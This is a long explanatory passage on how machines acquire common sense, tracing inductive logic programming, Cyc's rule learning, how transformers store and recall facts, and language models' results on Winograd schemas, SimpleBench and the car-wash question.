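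Several hypotheses usually fitted the results, so the program also chose the next experiment. *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001) reported simulations in which the program reached 80% accuracy in four days, compared with six days for choosing experiments at random and ten for always choosing the cheapest. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) reported that, with a real robot, the program chose experiments about as well as people did. It cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. Biologists already knew the answers, so the program's results were easy to check, but it had discovered nothing new.

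The team then built Adam, a larger robot that could start up to 1,000 experiments a day. Yeast appeared to have 13 enzymes whose genes were missing from Adam's database, and Adam's task was to find those genes. Adam proposed 20 pairings of a gene with an enzyme, and its experiments supported 12 that had no previous evidence. Another six were already in the scientific literature. Of the remaining two, one had only weak support and the other was probably wrong. The researchers tested three of the 20 by hand, and their results agreed with Adam's.

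Inductive logic programming had almost no part in these new discoveries. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 report on Adam, the purely logical way of generating hypotheses was "too inefficient" for a model of the whole of yeast metabolism. The team replaced it with a standard method from biology, in which Adam looked up genes that produce the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched yeast for genes with similar sequences. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that a logical model, written in Prolog, still identified the reactions with no known gene and helped to choose which nutrients to test. A statistical method called random forests, which combines many decision trees, then analysed the growth measurements.

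Adam's probable mistake resembles those of the expert systems. Adam inferred that a gene called BCY1 produced the enzyme glutaminase, because all 11 nutrients it tested affected the growth of a strain without that gene. But BCY1 helps to control other enzymes, which alone might explain the results. Adam's model included nothing about how cells control their enzymes, so the program could not generate this explanation.

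The logical approach has since become more efficient. *Boolean Matrix Logic Programming for Active Learning of Gene Functions* (2025) applies it to a metabolic model of a whole organism. The method represents the logic program as tables of ones and zeros, which a computer can process much faster.

### Why the successes did not spread

In both projects, people had prepared the problem before the learning began. A commercial chemistry program converted the mutagenesis molecules into facts about atoms and bonds, using 233 atom types and eight bond types. In Adam, other software turned light readings from yeast cultures into growth curves. Classical inductive logic programming cannot by itself turn a photograph or a sound recording into statements such as `parent(ann, mary)`.

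Ordinary text poses a similar problem. A learner treats each name as referring to one thing, but "dad" refers to a different person in almost every family. Text also rarely supplies negative examples, because few writers mention that a cup is not a parent.

Errors in the data are another problem. Most systems can tolerate some, but somebody has to decide how many. In the mutagenesis study, the researchers let each clause cover up to five negative examples.

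Results also depend heavily on the background knowledge that experts choose. On the 188 compounds, adding elementary chemical concepts raised Progol's accuracy from 82% to 88%. These concepts, such as rings and nitro groups, were simple and useful for many problems in chemistry, but a chemist had to know they were worth defining. Experts also can't just supply every concept that might be relevant, because each one enlarges the search.

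A system that could reliably invent the concepts it lacked would depend less on experts. *ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still describes this ability, called predicate invention, as a critical bottleneck. In its experiments, Aleph had to learn nine kinds of poker hand, disguised as trains whose cars had shapes and numbered loads. When each card had a fixed position, Aleph learned the correct rule for six of the nine. When the cars had no fixed order, like cards in a real game, it learned none. Aleph dates from around 2001 and cannot invent predicates, so this is not a test of the best current systems. It does show how badly a learner can fail on simple concepts without the right vocabulary.

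### Learning from noisy and raw data

In 2018 Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind published differentiable inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules in the way that neural networks adjust their parameters. It goes through these steps:

1. The program uses templates to generate possible clauses and gives each one an adjustable weight.
2. It applies all the clauses for a fixed number of steps. Each conclusion gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false.
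3. It compares these values with the correct answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.
4. After many repetitions, a person can read off the clauses with the highest weights as an ordinary logic program.

One wrong example shifts the weights only slightly, so the method tolerates errors much better than a strict search does. It learned short programs about family relations, arithmetic and graphs, and usually still succeeded when a tenth of the training labels were wrong. It could also learn from pictures of handwritten digits, for example to judge whether one digit was less than another, but only after a neural network already trained to recognise digits had turned the pictures into symbols.

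The method needed a lot of memory because it considered every candidate clause at once. To reduce memory use, Evans and Grefenstette allowed each predicate at most two arguments and two clauses, with no more than two conditions per clause. These limits allow the grandparent rule but exclude Cyc's rule that people become happy when they learn of a loved one's significant accomplishment.

The Apperception Engine, which Evans and colleagues described in 2021, learns without labelled examples. It takes a sequence of observations and searches for a short set of rules that would produce them, including rules about unobserved objects. Evans and colleagues tested it on nursery tunes, patterns of cells that change by simple rules, and objects that pass behind one another. It predicted missing observations better than the neural networks they compared it with, and did about as well as people on number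 and letter sequences from intelligence tests.

A later version used images to learn the rules of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes blocks around a warehouse. It learned to recognise the objects and predict their movements at the same time, so nobody had to label the blocks first. A rule about what happens to a block when someone pushes it is a small piece of common sense. But the levels were tiny, and objects in Sokoban always obey the same few rules, whereas a real box may be too heavy to move or may tip over.

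### Rule learning inside Cyc

Cycorp's researchers tried rule learning themselves in about 2005. In *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues ran FOIL on ten predicates from Cyc and got about 300 rules. Cyc helped with the shortage of negative examples by generating plausible statements that turned out to be false. For instance, it might generate the statement that an artificial intelligence researcher who lives in Austin works for Cycorp.

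Reviewers judged 7.5% of the rules they checked to be correct and another 35% to need only minor editing. Each reviewer could check about 20 rules an hour, which would yield one or two correct rules and seven that needed small changes. Human experts wrote about three rules an hour from scratch, so reviewing could have been almost three times as fast as writing if the edits took no extra time. These figures come from early trials, and Witbrock and colleagues did not report whether the new rules helped Cyc answer more questions.

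Somebody also had to select the predicates, and choosing only ten limited the number of possible clause bodies. Cyc had nearly 15,000 predicates in mid-2004. If each of them related two things, a clause with up to three conditions and four variables could have about 2.3 quadrillion possible bodies.

Cabral, Kahlert and colleagues (2005), in *Converting Semantic Meta-Knowledge into Inductive Bias*, wanted to use Cyc's ontology to reduce this search. Cyc contained assertions that only an organisation can have headquarters and that headquarters are in a geographical region. Their method turned such assertions into mode declarations for Aleph, so that Aleph would not consider clauses that treat Munich as a company. This is a sensible way to combine the two approaches, because it uses Cyc's hand-written knowledge for work that an expert would otherwise have to do.

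A person still had to choose the relation to learn and the predicates that might help to define it. The method also worked less well when two categories overlapped without one containing the other, as "male animal" and "monarch" do. Of randomly chosen pairs of Cyc's collections, 35% overlapped in this way. Cabral and colleagues had not yet tested whether any of this improved learning, and called those tests the next and most important stage.

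### Reading the web and watching people

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was a more ambitious attempt to learn broad knowledge. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and ran it continuously. They gave it 123 categories, such as athletes and cities, along with 55 relations between them and a few examples of each. NELL searched web pages for phrases and tables that contained known examples, used those phrases and tables to find new examples, and added the best-supported results to its knowledge base.

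*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson et al.) reported that NELL had collected over 242,000 beliefs after 67 days, of which an estimated 74% were correct, leaving about 63,000 errors. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the first third of the run to under 60% in the last, because NELL used its own mistakes as evidence for further ones.

A version of FOIL inside NELL learned rules from these beliefs, such as that an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league. Each rule had a probability, which suited uncertain data better than strict entailment, and people screened the rules before NELL used them. By 2011 NELL had about 600 rules. But most of its knowledge came from its text-reading methods, and much of it was about subjects such as sports teams and companies. NELL eventually accumulated more than 80 million beliefs, held with varying confidence, including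 that tea goes with biscuits.

Other researchers used inductive logic programming to learn rules about actions. In 2015 Nikos Katzouris and colleagues in Athens used surveillance videos of a public space to learn rules for when two people start or stop meeting or walking together. A typical rule might be that two people start walking together when both are walking and they are close to each other. Such rules are closer to common sense than rules about a sports league. But people had already labelled who was walking or standing still in each frame, and the researchers supplied axioms about time, such as that a situation continues until something ends it.

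### A fair comparison with Cyc

Inductive logic programming has a better scientific record than Cyc. Its researchers mostly claimed to have a method for learning rules, and they published experiments that others could repeat. Srinivasan and colleagues made their data, background definitions and program settings available, and reported that the results did not support their original conjecture. Cycorp released OpenCyc and ResearchCyc to outsiders but not the full system, so outsiders could not check most of its results by repeating the experiments.

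Cyc covered far more of everyday life, though. It had 3.3 million assertions by March 2005, while a typical inductive logic programming project ended with a handful of rules about a single subject. Researchers rarely combined those rules into a larger store, so decades of successful experiments produced nothing like Cyc's knowledge base. Rule learning also didn't spare Cycorp the work of writing common sense by hand. FOIL needed many well-organised facts before it could propose everyday rules, and a person then had to discard or correct most of those rules.

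Researchers in 2025 and 2026 are still mainly trying to make the search faster and reduce how much an expert has to supply. Several recent systems, including the one that Yu and colleagues built around Aleph, get the missing predicates from a language model.

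## How does a language model come to hold everyday knowledge without being told it?

Rule learners such as Progol needed facts that somebody had already written in logic. A language model starts from ordinary text, and the basic aim of its training is to predict the next token. The model learns everyday knowledge because that knowledge improves its predictions.

### Why prediction rewards knowledge of the world

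In Lenat and Marcus's sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. Cyc's staff resolved such cases with hand-written assertions, including that a horse keeps the same head all its life and that the head is about a tenth the size of the body.

Suppose the first sentence appears in a model's training text and continues "so the groom dried the horse". A model that treats the horse and the barn as equally likely to be wet might give "horse" a probability of 0.4, for an error of −ln 0.4 = 0.92. A model whose parameters connect heads with horses might give it 0.8, for an error of 0.22. These probabilities are invented. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the error, so it favours parameters that resolve what "its" refers to.

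A language model can pick up common sense from text even though writers leave it unstated, because it affects what they do write. For example, writers who never mention that barns lack heads still describe horses, but not barns, turning their heads.

In *Words as Difference Makers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch (2026) compares training a language model to an experiment in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time. Changing "head" to "roof" changes which words are likely to come next, while changing "horse" to "pony" mostly does not. A large body of text contains huge numbers of such variations. Pietsch bases his argument on how training works and did not measure anything inside a model.

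A model could also get the horse right just because "horse" and "head" often appear near each other. That shortcut lowers the error too, so we can't tell from good predictions alone whether a model has learned anything more general. One reason to expect that it has is that it lacks the space to memorise all its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorised particular passages until they reached this capacity, then relied more on reusable patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 520 tokens for every bit it can store.

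Small-scale evidence suggests that networks learn rules when doing so saves space. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to memorise invented facts. In one set, a third of the facts followed from the others, as "Ann is Carl's grandmother" follows from "Ann is Bob's mother" and "Bob is Carl's parent". For sets of 360 facts or more, memorising these related facts took a smaller network than memorising the same number of unrelated ones, but only when the researchers tuned the training settings thoroughly. The training included no instruction to look for a rule, whereas Progol and Metagol needed background knowledge and a language bias to find one like this.

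### How a transformer recalls a fact

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Given "The capital of France is", a transformer goes through these steps:

1. **Word vectors.** It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers that training has adjusted. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,560 numbers per token.
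2. **Attention.** For each token, an attention layer gives every earlier token a weight and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. This can carry information about "France" to the vector for "is", where the model makes its prediction.
3. **Feed-forward layer.** This layer processes each token's vector separately and can add associated information, such as "Paris".
4. **Repetition.** The model repeats the second and third steps with different parameters in each layer. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers.
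5. **Output.** It compares the final vector for "is" with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

A simplified formula for the feed-forward layer shows why people compare it to a lookup table:

new x = x + Σᵢ max(0, kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector, and each neuron i has two vectors, kᵢ and vᵢ. The product kᵢ · x measures how well x matches the pattern kᵢ. If the product is positive, the neuron adds vᵢ, scaled by that product. A neuron whose k matches "France" together with "capital of", and whose v points towards "Paris", works like a table entry for the capital of France.

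Petroni and colleagues showed in 2019 that language models could serve as rough knowledge bases, though nobody had entered facts into them. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as memories made of pairs of vectors. Meng and colleagues (2022) altered the activity inside a model and traced most factual recall to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. In 2023, Geva's group found that attention carries information about the subject to where the model uses it.

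Later work suggests that transformers don't always store facts as a table. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's vector already contained all the answers about that subject, added together, and the feed-forward layer only selected the one that answered the question.

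To test this, the researchers froze the feed-forward layer, made up a new set of facts and wrote them into the subjects' vectors. The layer got many of the new answers right without further training, which a table of the old facts could not have done. When the vectors were too small to hold everything, about 80% of the wrong answers were facts about the right subject but the wrong relation, such as a person's birthplace instead of their job. In five full-sized language models, simple linear formulas could also extract many answers from the subject's vector, but the researchers did not test whether those models use the answers in that form.

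The location of facts also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward layers do. The lookup table is therefore a reasonable description of one mechanism, but each fact does not necessarily have its own entry.

### Concepts as directions

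A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of the model's activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The further the activity extends in the "Texas" direction, the more strongly the model is representing Texas.

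Two numbers are enough to store three concepts in this way. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart, can represent concepts A, B and C. If only A is present, measuring along A gives 1, while measuring along B or C gives −0.5. Neurons that ignore negative values will then detect only A. If A and B are both present, each gives a weaker signal of 0.5. Superposition works well when few of the possible concepts are present at once, which is true of most sentences.

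A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to undo this mixing. It learns to reconstruct the model's activity by adding up directions from a large dictionary, and its training penalises it for using many at once. People or other language models then label each direction by examining the passages that activate it most strongly.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related tool called a transcoder, which imitates what the feed-forward layers do instead of reconstructing their activity. This lets researchers trace how one feature activates another and draw the result as a graph. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, their largest dictionary had 30 million features. Cyc has about 30 million assertions, but a feature is more like one of Cyc's concepts than an assertion.

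### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known circuit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The model might have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

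In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these promoted "Austin". The researchers then changed the activity in the original model to check the graph:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
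- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The California result is the strongest evidence that the model takes two steps, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce Sacramento. But the graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut at the same time.

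Other researchers have since found the same steps in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces them through 23 ordinary neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, without using a dictionary of features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that an automated method found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions.

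Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, followed the process through the layers of Gemma 3 4B. They used the Jacobian lens, which converts a vector inside a model into the words that vector tends to lead to. Anthropic had used the same lens in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026). When the model was asked about a US city, the state was typically among the lens's top five words at the city's name from layer 7 onwards. When the researchers replaced that state with another at the same place, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 tests. It never did so after random changes of the same kind.

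From layer 23 onward, "Texas" was also readable at the last word of the question, but replacing it there with another state made the model answer with that state's capital in at most 8% of tests. A concept can therefore be readable in a place where the model does not use it, which is a good reason to distrust claims based only on reading a model's activity.

Gemma answered only 25 of the 46 questions about US cities correctly, and in most of its errors it gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa. A model can hold two facts and still fail to combine them. Writing out the intermediate answer can help, because the model can then start a new, one-step question from "Florida". Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, this greatly reduces the network size needed for long chains of steps.

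### How much can a model store?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models store by training them on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. A birth city chosen at random from 200 takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits to store. The city of work takes no additional bits, because it follows from the employer. Everything about one person except the name comes to about 47.6 bits, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reused the test.

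The models stored about two bits per parameter, over a wide range of sizes. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they had done more than memorise the wording. Even models without feed-forward layers came close to two bits per parameter, which is another reason to doubt that only those layers store knowledge.

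The figure depends on the training conditions:

- Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times. With 100 appearances, storage fell to one bit per parameter.
- Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training made no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.
- When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, storage of useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two.

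Later tests give similar numbers. Basareh and colleagues got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger sets of unrelated facts, the largest of which had only 49,920 facts. Morris and colleagues found 3.6 bits per parameter, but they used random sequences rather than facts, so the two results don't directly conflict.

For full-sized models the evidence is less direct. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked increasingly obscure questions of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. A storage limit would produce this pattern, but the study does not measure that limit in bits.

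### Would Cyc fit?

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how large a model would have to be to store Cyc's 30 million assertions. We assume that each assertion links two concepts with one predicate in one microtheory, and that every choice is independent and equally likely. The counts come from different years: about 15,000 predicates in 2004, 1.5 million concepts in 2021 and 10,000 microtheories in 2023.

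| Part of the assertion | Bits |
|---|---|
| One of 15,000 predicates | 13.9 |
| Two of 1.5 million concepts | 41.0 |
| One of 10,000 microtheories | 13.3 |
| Total | 68.2 |

Thirty million assertions would take about 2 billion bits, which would fit in a model with about 1 billion parameters at two bits per parameter. Many of Cyc's rules are longer than this estimate assumes. If the average assertion needed four times as many bits and the model stored only one bit per parameter, it would need about 8 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. Under the first estimate's assumptions, the 100 million assertions that Lenat wanted by 2007 would need 3.4 billion parameters.

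The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because Cyc's assertions are far from random and a model can use their regularities to save space. Legs, for example, go with dogs much more often than with prime numbers. The estimate is too low in other respects. A working model also needs parameters for grammar and its other abilities, and the estimate assumes that the training text states every assertion often enough for the model to learn it. Ordinary text hardly ever states that barns have no heads, and Allen-Zhu and Li's test does not measure how efficiently a model learns things that text only implies.

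The calculation shows that storage space is unlikely to stop a model from holding as much common sense as Cyc, but it can't show that any particular model has learned Cyc's assertions or could reason with them reliably.

### What the tracing methods leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. Those prompts excluded the easiest predictions, but also the ones the original model got wrong. Neither figure measures how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain, and no such figure exists for any large language model.

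The tool can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small artificial model whose workings are known to show that the type of transcoder used on Claude can make a multi-step process look like a set of one-step links. Some of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could be such an error. The Sacramento result is more reliable because it came from changing the original model.

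Most of these experiments also concern facts such as capitals and birthplaces, which are easy to score because each question has one short answer. The knowledge that a horse has a head is harder to trace, because it affects a model's predictions in many sentences and may not be stored in any one place.

The sentence about the barn would be especially hard to trace with these graphs. A transformer connects "its head" to the horse through attention, which moves information between words. Ameisen and colleagues took the attention weights as given, so their graphs can show what information moved from "horse" to a later word, but not why it came from "horse" rather than "barn".

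## Do language models now have the common sense Cyc was meant to supply?

Researchers can test whether a language model correctly interprets ambiguous pronouns, such as "its" in a sentence where "its head" means the horse's, but they cannot yet trace how it does so. Lenat used such pronouns to argue that machines needed Cyc, although Cycorp never published Cyc's score on a standard set of them. Researchers have tested language models on many versions of this test since 2018, and scores rose so fast that the test's designers began to doubt that it measured common sense.

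### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Lenat's sentence about the police and the demonstrators is a variant of one that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." As in Lenat's version, changing "feared" to "advocated" changes who "they" refers to, here from the councilmen to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same with either verb, so readers must be using something else, apparently their knowledge that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit and that people who call for violence give officials such a reason.

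In 2010 Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed using pairs like this to test machine understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for these pairs, called Winograd schemas. The two sentences differ by only a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. The rules exclude "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills cannot be pregnant. They also exclude a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Pairing the sentences guards against simpler tricks too, because a program that always picks the nearest noun gets exactly one of each pair right.

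The only competition based on the challenge took place in 2016. Six programs tried 60 pronoun problems, and the best got 58% right. Most of the other programs used hand-written knowledge that covered only the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

Language models then improved quickly. In May 2019 one reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. A common method was to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and choose the version to which the model assigned the higher probability. For the best systems, researchers also trained the model on thousands of similar problems first.

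Kocijan and colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a program needs common sense to work out pronouns. The group included Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to design the challenge. Other researchers had raised the same objection years before machines met the standard. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that people would devise clever tricks that solved this one type of problem without any understanding. Ed Hovy thought that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

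### Surface cues and leaked answers

Researchers found that a program could get 37 of the 273 sentences right from word associations alone. One described a tree that crashed through a roof, followed by "Now, I have to get it repaired." People talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees, so a program could use that association to choose the roof as the meaning of "it."

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for less obvious cues by removing information a person would need. They deleted both nouns from the sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and asked the model RoBERTa to choose between the nouns. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

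They also gave credit only when the model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered RoBERTa's score from 89.7% to 79.4%. About a tenth of the answers were wrong and about a fifth of the pairs contained an error, so each failed pair must have contained just one. In those pairs the model chose the same noun both times, although the word that differed between the sentences should have changed its answer. Its score was still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

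RoBERTa had trained on more than 40,000 similar problems. Elazar and colleagues found that, without such training, the models they tested did no better than chance under stricter scoring. They concluded that much of the models' apparent common sense came from the practice problems. This objection is weaker for later models, which need only a few examples to show them the format.

The practice problems came from WinoGrande, a collection that Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) designed to be harder to solve with surface cues. They paid people online to write the problems. To remove those with hidden patterns, they trained 64 simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the sentences and discarded problems that the classifiers solved too reliably. One discarded problem described a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A classifier could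 solve it by matching a positive word with the thing the monkey liked. In one problem they kept, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school".

People got 94% of the WinoGrande problems right, while the best models of 2019 got between 59% and 79%, depending on how many training problems they were trained on. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023 when given a few examples.

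Another problem is that models may have seen the test questions during training. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public collection of training text contains 58% of the original Winograd sentences. The same collection contains only 22 of the 1,267 WinoGrande problems used in the study, and models trained on it did not do significantly better on those 22. Memorised answers may therefore have inflated scores on the original challenge, but they explain little of the success on WinoGrande.

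Gevers and colleagues then reworded the WinoGrande problems so that the missing noun came at the end. Every model they tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%, and the decline affected physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal problems alike. The researchers took this as evidence that the original scores overstate how well the models reason.

They changed the scoring along with the wording, which weakens that conclusion. On the original problems they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the words after each noun, but on the reworded ones they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. Their method also gave Gemma 2 27B only 66% on the original problems, although Google had reported 83.7%. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the result does not show how well current models perform on reworded problems.

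### A model writes down common sense

Some researchers continued to collect common sense as separate statements, in simpler forms than Cyc's. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a network of words and phrases joined by 36 kinds of relation, such as "a net is used for catching fish". The network grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from the public, and it also uses part of OpenCyc. It had more than 21 million links, but about 18 million came from the online dictionary Wiktionary, and many of those concern words rather than the world.

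*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 877,000 if-then descriptions of events, covering their causes, their effects and people's reactions to them. For example, if X compliments Y, Y will probably return the compliment. *COMET* (2019) trained language models on ATOMIC and ConceptNet to write new entries. Human judges accepted up to 77.5% of the new ATOMIC entries and 91.7% of the new ConceptNet entries.

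West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, went further and had a general language model write a whole collection. They used the following steps:

1. They showed GPT-3 a few events at a time from a list of 100 that people had written, such as "X looks at flowers". GPT-3 produced 165,000 more.
2. A smaller version of GPT-3 completed each event in seven ways, including what X needed beforehand, what X would want next and what might prevent the event. It wrote ten completions of each kind.
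3. People judged 10,000 of the results, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train a second model, the critic, to recognise bad statements.
4. The critic filtered the whole collection. It could reject, for example, the claim that X is wearing a shirt because X cannot find it.

West and colleagues compared the results with statements of the same seven kinds from a later, human-written version of ATOMIC. Paid raters judged a sample from each collection.

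| Collection | Statements | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| Written by GPT-3, strictest filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

After filtering, the machine-written collection was four times as large as the human one, and raters rejected its statements about a quarter as often. West and colleagues estimated that generating it cost about $6,000, against $40,000 for the human version. They also trained a small model on the filtered collection. Raters accepted 87.5% of that model's new statements, compared with 73.3% for GPT-3, which was about 100 times larger.

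Lenat had hoped for a similar division of labour between people and Cyc. GPT-3's acceptance rate was much higher than the roughly 50% in Cycorp's 2006 trial, but GPT-3's task was easier because its statements stayed in English.

Those statements are also much looser than Cyc's. One published example is that if X starts running, X gets in shape. A rater can reasonably accept this, but a program that used it as a rule would conclude that anyone who ran for a bus became fit. Cyc's staff spent much of their time on this kind of problem. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can state a great deal of everyday knowledge, but the statements are not ready for long chains of deduction.

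### Three failures from 2023

Lenat and Marcus gave three examples of ChatGPT mistakes that no person would make. It wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then wrote that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave wrong answers when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round.

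The answer about Romeo follows directly from what ChatGPT had just written. The question about Putin requires a little reasoning about other minds, since an adult almost certainly believes what every adult knows. The skateboard question requires some idea of how a wheel moves along the ground.

Three conversations are too few to show how often ChatGPT made such mistakes. Asking later models the same questions would also provide little evidence, because they may have been trained on text that discusses those questions. Tests with many questions of this kind are more informative.

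One such test is SimpleBench, which covers space, time, social situations and deliberately misleading wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six possible answers each, and every model answers each question five times. Random guessing would score about 17%. On the SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 17.8%, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then the best, scored 76.4%.

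By autumn 2026 the best models had passed the human average of 83.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. In mid-November the introduction to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still gave the top score as 81.9%, for "Claude Fable". The introduction was probably out of date, since Tabbit lists that score for the older Fable 5, but Tabbit could not recheck its figures later.

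The human average comes from nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, more than Fable 5.1's lead. People also missed about one question in six, so some SimpleBench questions go beyond what nearly everyone finds obvious. The scores therefore don't establish that models have more common sense than people. But the models' rise from near chance to roughly human level in about two years is much too large to be a sampling error.

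### Should you walk to the car wash?

In early 2026 a new question spread online: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of the 53 chose walking.

The tester then asked every model ten more times, and only five models were right every time, according to felix089's forum post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten runs. In the earlier single run, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both chosen walking. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

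The models' explanations suggest that they went wrong by giving the answer that usually suits questions about short trips, which this one resembles. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes a model that recommended walking because starting the car and finding a space would take longer. That is good advice for most errands of 50 metres.

Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, and only about 70% chose driving, roughly GPT-5's rate. The question leaves out where the car is, so a careful reader could suppose it is already at the car wash. When someone added that the dirty car was parked in the driveway, two Claude models that had failed all ten runs answered correctly. This was a small informal trial, but it suggests that the models had the necessary knowledge and did not apply it to the original question.

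The best-known models that failed are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so we can infer little from these results about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The results are still useful evidence of how common sense fails in a language model. Opper's models failed on a very simple question when the best model already scored over 76% on SimpleBench.

### Robots, unfamiliar games and guessing

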